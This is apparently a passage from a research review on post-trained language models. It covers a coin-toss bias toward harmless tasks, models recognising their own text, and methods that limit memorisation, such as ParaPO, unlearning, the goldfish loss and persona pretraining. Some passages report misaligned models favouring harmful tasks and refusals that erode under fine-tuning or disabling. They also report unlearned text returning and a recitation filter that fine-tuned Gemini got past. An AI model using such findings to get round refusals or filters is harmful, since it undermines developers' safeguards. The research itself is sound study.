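Researchers can test these theories on text that the Assistant doesn't write, such as users' messages. The post-training loss normally leaves out these messages, so if the Assistant is just a character that the model plays on its own turns, the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect what the model expects a user to write.

Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message ended just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, it consistently favoured the task that Claude prefers. Its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

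Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on open models, pairing each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones. Each of the 100 pairs appeared in four versions, covering both task orders and both ways of assigning heads and tails, so that a general tendency to favour "heads" or the first task would cancel out. The bias is the average probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, with the two probabilities scaled to add up to 1.

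| Post-trained model | Bias | Probability of the harmless outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.66 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.58 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 79 |

The base models stayed close to 50%, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. The bias generally grew with size, though the rise in the table isn't perfectly steady. One small Gemma model leaned slightly towards the harmful task.

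The bias towards harmless tasks probably doesn't come from the user messages in post-training data, because safety training contains many harmful requests and should make a model predict more of them. Nguyen also tested models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The user messages in that training were harmless, and only the Assistant's answers were bad. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and finance versions favoured the harmful task, with biases of −0.14 and −0.17. In the Qwen models, the bias shrank but stayed positive. The prediction about the user therefore changed along with the Assistant's character.

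In another check, Nguyen asked each model directly which task in a pair it would rather do. The stronger its preference for the harmless task, the more it tended to bias the coin, with a correlation of 0.46 across all pairs.

These results rule out the strictest version of the simulator view for post-trained models, in which the predictor stays neutral and only the character it usually plays changes. The Assistant's traits may instead affect how the model represents other speakers, as Marks and colleagues suggest. Or the network as a whole may have acquired preferences, so that the character and the predictor are no longer separate. Nguyen notes that janus described Claude 3 Opus in this second way in 2025. Both explanations predict a biased coin. Nguyen proposes training models into several distinct characters and checking whether the bias follows each one. A version of the test in which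 neither the user nor the Assistant has to do the task would show whether the bias extends to events that don't involve the Assistant.

The effect is also easy to overstate, because a fair coin gives the model no other evidence and so even a modest preference shows clearly. Odds of 79 to 21 are less than 4 to 1, and a few words of context could outweigh them. A model with this bias could still predict a villain's next line well once the story has made clear who is speaking.

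Nguyen traced the bias through the Olmo 32B checkpoints. In the Instruct line it was absent after SFT and appeared at DPO, while in the Think line it never appeared. The DPO data for Instruct ranks chat answers, whereas the DPO data for Think contrasts stronger and weaker reasoning. Nguyen infers that the bias comes from preferences about how an assistant should behave, not from DPO itself. This is plausible but unproven, since the two lines also differ in other ways.

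### Recognising its own text

Post-trained models also process their own writing differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, the uncertainty in a model's next-token prediction:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability and about 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages. Web pages are less predictable than chatbot answers, which makes this comparison unfair, so the researchers had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

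The base version of Llama made no such distinction, but the "own" text in that comparison came from the instruct version. A test on Olmo 3 32B avoided this problem by testing each checkpoint on text it had written. The base model again showed almost no difference. After SFT, the model had lower entropy on its own text only when the text was in the Assistant's turn. After DPO, the effect also appeared in the user's turn and without any chat format, and RLVR strengthened it. DPO again seems to be the stage at which an effect tied to the Assistant's turn spreads beyond it.

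Part of the mechanism is that the network tracks how surprising each incoming token was, and more surprise makes its next prediction less certain. A model's own words are rarely surprising by this measure, so its uncertainty stays low. Base models have a weaker form of this mechanism, which suggests that post-training strengthened it. "Recognition" is a generous term for the effect, because low surprise could produce much of it without any idea of authorship.

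G. and Lindsey also found that post-trained models largely settle on a topic before writing the first word of an answer to an open-ended prompt, while base models leave it open. When the researchers made a model start on a different topic, its uncertainty rose. This differs from the twenty-questions picture, in which the model commits to nothing in advance, though a topic is a much looser commitment than a particular object or character.

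Models can also say whether they wrote a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and almost never for human ones. But the probability was about as high for summaries by a base model, so it seems to recognise a type of text more than a particular author.

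When the same model had written the summaries in character, it identified them as its own with a probability of 0.89 if the character was a librarian, but only 0.05 if it was a pirate. The model treats text as its own only if the style is close enough to the Assistant's.

G. then had the model judge authorship while playing each of 22 characters. For characters close to the Assistant, such as the professor, how predictable the text was to that character was enough to predict the model's judgements. For distinctive characters, such as the dragon or Shakespeare, a better guide was how much more predictable the text was to that character than to the Assistant. G. also tried every other character as the point of comparison, and the Assistant ranked among the best three of 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but it suggests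 that the model plays distinctive characters partly as departures from the Assistant, a default that a base model doesn't have.

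## Can training keep the wanted behaviours and drop the unwanted ones?

Developers can train a model to recite much less, but the simplest method also stops it from quoting famous texts when users ask for them. A version with a switch keeps most of those quotations, which shows that the text is still in the weights. Other methods, which begin in pretraining, can keep a model from learning long passages whole, help its outputs stay varied, or give the Assistant chosen values. Few studies of these methods check whether the results last through further fine-tuning.

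### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen and colleagues designed ParaPO (paraphrase preference optimisation) to reduce recitation in general, without listing the texts to protect. It has three steps.

1. Find passages that the model recites. The researchers gave the model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely.
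2. Have another language model rewrite each passage in different words with the same meaning.
3. Train the model by DPO, with the paraphrase as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one.

The table shows the Llama 3.1 8B base model's results, in percentages, on the same four tests that the researchers used to track Tulu 3 through its training.

| Version | Web passages recited | Book passages recited | Eleven-word runs found in the Pile | Famous texts quoted on request |
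|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Unlearning books, gradient ascent | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Unlearning books, NPO | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |

ParaPO cut the recitation of books by 90%, although it trained the model only on web text and on none of the test passages. The model therefore learned something general about memorised text. Its probabilities on 10,000 web documents outside the training set support this. Many of the passages to which the original model had given the highest probabilities became clearly less probable, while most others hardly changed.

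The contrast between the two versions of a passage matters. SFT on the same paraphrases had little effect, because it never made the originals less likely. Training on random passages also worked less well, probably because the model had memorised neither version and so had less basis for telling them apart.

However, ParaPO nearly eliminated Llama's ability to quote on request. The training pairs contain no user requests, so the model learned to avoid memorised wording whether or not a user asked for it. The loss was smaller in Qwen2.5 7B, where successful quotation fell from 31.0% to 12.5%. Llama also became slightly worse at other tasks, and its GSM8K score fell from 58.0 to 53.5.

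ParaPO also targets wording rather than content. In a story-writing test with Tulu 3 8B, the share of stories that reused more than two characters from an existing book went from 5.9% to 6.4% after ParaPO training.

### A switch for copying

Chen and colleagues added one of two system prompts to each training pair so that the model would still produce the wanted quotations. The preferred text was the paraphrase when the prompt was "Copying: No", as before, and the original when it was "Copying: Yes". Ordinary preference data made up the other half of the training set. The table gives the results for Tulu 3 8B in per cent.

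| Test | Before ParaPO | Before ParaPO, with an instruction to be original | After, "Copying: No" | After, "Copying: Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages recited | 19.9 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Book passages recited | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Eleven-word runs found in the Pile | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Famous texts quoted on request | 28.0 | 17.3 | 10.5 | 27.5 |

The switch works because the reward now depends on the prompt. It also shows that ParaPO suppresses some text that the model still stores. The same weights quoted 27.5% of the famous texts under one instruction and 10.5% under the other, so at least 17% of these texts were stored but withheld when the instruction turned copying off. Under the Munich court's reasoning about song lyrics, such a model would still contain copies.

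This evidence covers only text that the model recites under the "Yes" setting. Recitation of books stayed near zero in both settings, so comparing them doesn't show whether the model still has those passages memorised. Tulu 3 had already stopped continuing most of them before ParaPO.

The "No" setting also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers to ordinary requests, from 32.8 to 23.9. In the "Yes" setting the score was 34.8. Training without the ordinary preference data almost eliminated web recitation in the "No" setting (0.1%), but the AlpacaEval score fell to 5.2. Someone also has to choose the setting, and a single conversation may need both, as when a user asks for an original poem and then for the text of the Gettysburg Address.

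### Unlearning chosen texts

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget particular text. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on that text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) resembles DPO but uses only the rejected response from each pair. Chen and colleagues applied both methods to the book collection that supplied their test passages, so these methods had a direct advantage on the book test.

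Both reduced book recitation to almost nothing but had little effect on creative writing. A developer would therefore have to identify every text that the model should forget. The effect also extended somewhat beyond the targeted texts in Llama, whose success at quoting famous texts fell from 26.5% to 17.0%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

A model that scores zero on a test of unlearned content may still retain that content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models can recover it after fine-tuning on harmless data, even when the data seems unrelated. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the problem to standard unlearning methods, which mainly alter the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity. Retraining easily reverses these changes. The paper proposes altering weaker patterns as well, and those changes largely survived retraining.

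*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides some evidence of more durable forgetting. Researchers made a model unlearn facts about five topics, then retrained it on two of them. After 200 steps of retraining, it correctly answered only 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics, and after 1,000 steps, 9 of 60. If the facts had only been suppressed, we would expect a much larger recovery. But the test used short facts, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a memorised novel.

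### Keeping variety through instruction tuning

Variety poses the opposite problem, because developers want to keep it but post-training reduces it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) first measured how the loss of variety changes with model size. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes, and the researchers measured variety as the entropy of these labels.

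The variety of stories increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in post-trained models. Asking for several stories at once, which is similar to verbalised sampling, increased the variety but did not close the gap with the base models.

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more variety because they fit the narrow post-training data more closely. In their training runs, models with a lower loss on that data produced less varied text, and adding examples reduced variety further. This agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' view that the data largely determines when variety falls.

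Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it:

p(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) × Q(y|x,z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and z is a short plan for its content. The sum runs over all possible plans. R is the probability of choosing a plan, and Q is the probability of writing the answer given that plan. Ordinary SFT changes both. Suppose a base model sets its stories equally often in four places, but 90% of the SFT stories take place in a village. A model that fits this data would also set 90% of its stories there, and the entropy of the location would fall from 1.39 to about 0.43. The aim is to learn Q from the SFT data and keep R from pretraining.

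In pretraining, the researchers put tags before each chunk of text, such as its topic, location and the people in it, so the model learns to predict a wide range of tags. In SFT, the tags for the answer come between the request and the answer, but training computes no loss on them, just as it normally computes none on the user's message. The finished model writes its own tags, then an answer that fits them. Software can hide the tags from the user.

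| Model size (billion weights) | Base model's entropy | After ordinary SFT | After anchored training | Share of the loss avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73 |
| 1 | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56 |
| 2.5 | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85 |

The 85% that Springer and colleagues highlight is the best of the three results. The labels may also favour their method, because the tags describe some of the same attributes, such as location. But anchored training also increased variety on three sets of chat prompts, where they compared the meanings of whole answers rather than labels.

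The method barely reduced accuracy. The largest anchored model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT, and it did slightly better on GSM8K. The extra work is in pretraining, where another language model has to write tags for the training text.

Developers can't get the method's full benefit by adding it to a finished base model. With tags only in SFT, the 1-billion-weight model scored 7.06 and got less than half of the full method's gain over ordinary SFT. The model also needs the tags when it answers. Without them, the largest anchored model scored 7.01, so it had kept a varied choice of plans, but its direct answers were not varied. The experiments stop at SFT, so they don't show whether the variety would survive DPO or reinforcement learning.

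### Removing duplicates

The methods described so far either deal with memorised text after the model has learned it or leave it alone. Developers can also prevent some memorisation by removing repeated text from the pretraining data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced about ten times less memorised text.

In later results, deduplication helped less with the text most prone to memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also found less memorisation overall, but passages that had occurred at least 408 times in the original data remained unusually easy to extract. The paper attributes this to copies that deduplication misses at this scale. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that deduplication hardly affected the most strongly memorised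 examples, perhaps because it had removed only about 3% of the data.

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that deduplication reduced memorisation only slightly in the Pythia family of open models. These models went through the deduplicated data one and a half times, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. The same concern applies to Olmo 3, whose developers repeated their best web text after removing duplicates.

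### The goldfish loss

A different approach keeps the repeated text but changes what the model learns from it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ Gᵢ × log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and N is the number of tokens that are not skipped. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat on the old mat" and the mask skips "old". The model still receives "old" as input when it predicts "mat", but it isn't trained to predict "old" itself. When it later generates the sentence, it may produce a different word there. The text then no longer matches the training passage, and the model tends to continue it differently.

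The goldfish loss chooses which tokens to skip using a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the preceding tokens into a number. That number determines whether the next token is skipped, so identical passages always have the same gaps. Random skipping would not work for repeated text, because the model could learn from one copy the tokens that were skipped in another.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect of skipping tokens in training with a passage of 256 tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.999 reproduces the whole passage 77% of the time. If the model skipped a third of the tokens in training and gives each of those a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to about 1%.

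In an extreme test, researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training, the model memorised 84 of them. When a quarter of the tokens were excluded from the loss, it memorised none. Models trained this way learned more slowly because fewer tokens contributed to the loss, but they caught up when they received more text. Researchers could still often work out whether a text had been in the training data, so the models had learned from it without being able to recite it.

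The largest use of the method is in Apertus (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The models have 8 and 70 billion weights and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, with only 2% skipped. That is about five tokens in a 256-token passage. If the model guessed each of these correctly with probability 0.95, it would still reproduce the passage about 77% of the time. If the probability were 0.3, it would do so about 0.2% of the time. Skipping so few tokens therefore works well only if those tokens are hard to predict.

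The goldfish loss worked well in practice. One team inserted passages from Project Gutenberg into the pretraining data up to 128 times each, then gave the base models the opening of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. In one test of the larger model, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.19 for passages it had seen 128 times and 0.18 for passages that were not inserted. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports scores above 0.95 for most such passages after ordinary training of an 8-billion-weight model, and always below 0.4 with the goldfish loss. Scores on other benchmarks were no worse.

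Hernández-Cano and colleagues also looked for failures and found that 22 of 10,672 passages had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many websites carry these texts with different line breaks or spacing. A single changed token alters the hash, so words hidden in one copy are visible in another. People often want a model to quote these texts, so the failure is partly convenient. But the same thing could happen to a recent novel if the data contained enough slightly different copies.

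The method works best from the start of training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports using it in continued training of existing models with 70 and 405 billion weights. The models' rate of exact recitation stayed close to the rate for unseen text, but it rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorised the words the method skips.

The Apertus team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026). The model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, still lists methods to prevent memorisation among the model's features.

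### Putting the Assistant's values into pretraining

If post-training mainly selects a character that the model already knows, developers could write a suitable character into the pretraining data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by inserting short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents, split evenly by amount of text between harmful and harmless ones. A language model wrote the comments from a constitution, a document that lists the values the Assistant should have. Each comment followed a special marker for the Assistant.

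The comments made up only 0.55% of the training text. The model still learned to predict most of the surrounding documents, including the harmful ones, so the method adds a character with values the developers chose, without removing the others. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in which the Assistant answers as that character, a step the researchers call persona binding.

The models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in midtraining, and others never. One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, each with a safe and a risky option. Models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than models given ordinary training, and 19 points less often than those given the comments only in midtraining. With smaller models and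 less data, the advantages were only about 2 and 4 points. Leaving harmful documents out of the loss did not produce the same improvement.

The gain on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the character from pretraining. In another check, Minder and colleagues removed every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. Models trained with the comments from the start still cited those articles at 21% of the usual rate, while models without the comments never cited them. Some of what the Assistant knew about its values must therefore have come from pretraining.

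The researchers measured values by the probabilities that models gave to fixed options, because small models often avoid choosing when they write freely. A preference for the safe option in such a test is weaker evidence than safe behaviour in a long task. Refusals were less durable than values. Midtraining alone strengthened them, but disabling the refusal mechanism made all the models comply with harmful requests.

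Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model did worse on the value tests, but those trained with comments from the start still scored higher than the others. On one test of harmful requests, compliance rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2% and recovered most of the loss on the value tests. The researchers did not test whether the character survives reinforcement learning.

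### Filters that block finished text

A filter checks what a model has written and can stop it from reaching the user. Google's Gemini has one for recitation. Liu and colleagues sometimes received an empty response marked "RECITATION", with a book's title and the position of the matching text. This happened with books including *Twilight*, *Sapiens* and *The Kite Runner*.

The filter does not change the weights, and it does not catch everything, since the fine-tuned Gemini still reproduced most of *Sapiens*. Liu and colleagues infer that Google must keep copies of the books to recognise them. That is plausible, though a filter can also compare hashes of short passages without storing readable text. Such a filter may miss a slightly altered passage, as the goldfish mask does.

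A filter's advantage over training is that it is separate from the model, so fine-tuning through the company's own service does not switch it off. But the filter offers no protection once someone can download the weights and run the model without it.

### What later fine-tuning does to each method

The table compares the methods. "No test" means that the studies discussed here did not measure the effect of later fine-tuning on that result.

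| Method | What happens to the unwanted behaviour or text | Main cost or weakness | After later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaPO | Suppresses memorised wording | Loses wanted quotations unless there is a switch | No test |
| Unlearning | Suppresses chosen texts or facts, and may erase some | Needs a list of targets | Content often returns, but some methods resist |
| Annotation-anchored training | Limits the loss of variety and removes no text | Needs tags in pretraining and in every answer | No test |
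| Deduplication | Prevents some memorisation | Misses copies with small differences | No test |
| Goldfish loss | Prevents the model from learning most passages whole | Slows learning and misses altered copies | No test |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining | Makes risky choices less likely and keeps other characters | Needs comments in pretraining and matching conversations | Values weaken but keep their lead, while refusals erode |
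| Output filter | Blocks some recitation and leaves the weights unchanged | Works only where the provider runs it | Still active in Gemini, but incomplete |

ParaPO is the clearest candidate for a retraining test, in which researchers could fine-tune a ParaPO model on other books and check whether it recites the book passages again. The same fine-tuning has already restored recitation in ordinary post-trained models, and ParaPO's switch shows that some text remains stored.

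The goldfish loss should withstand fine-tuning on other books better, because those books can't supply the words that the model never learned from the protected book. Fine-tuning on them could still make the model better at guessing those words, and training on the protected book itself would teach it those words. But a developer has to choose the goldfish loss before pretraining. For a model that already exists, the options are ParaPO, unlearning and filters, and none has been shown to remove a well-memorised book permanently.
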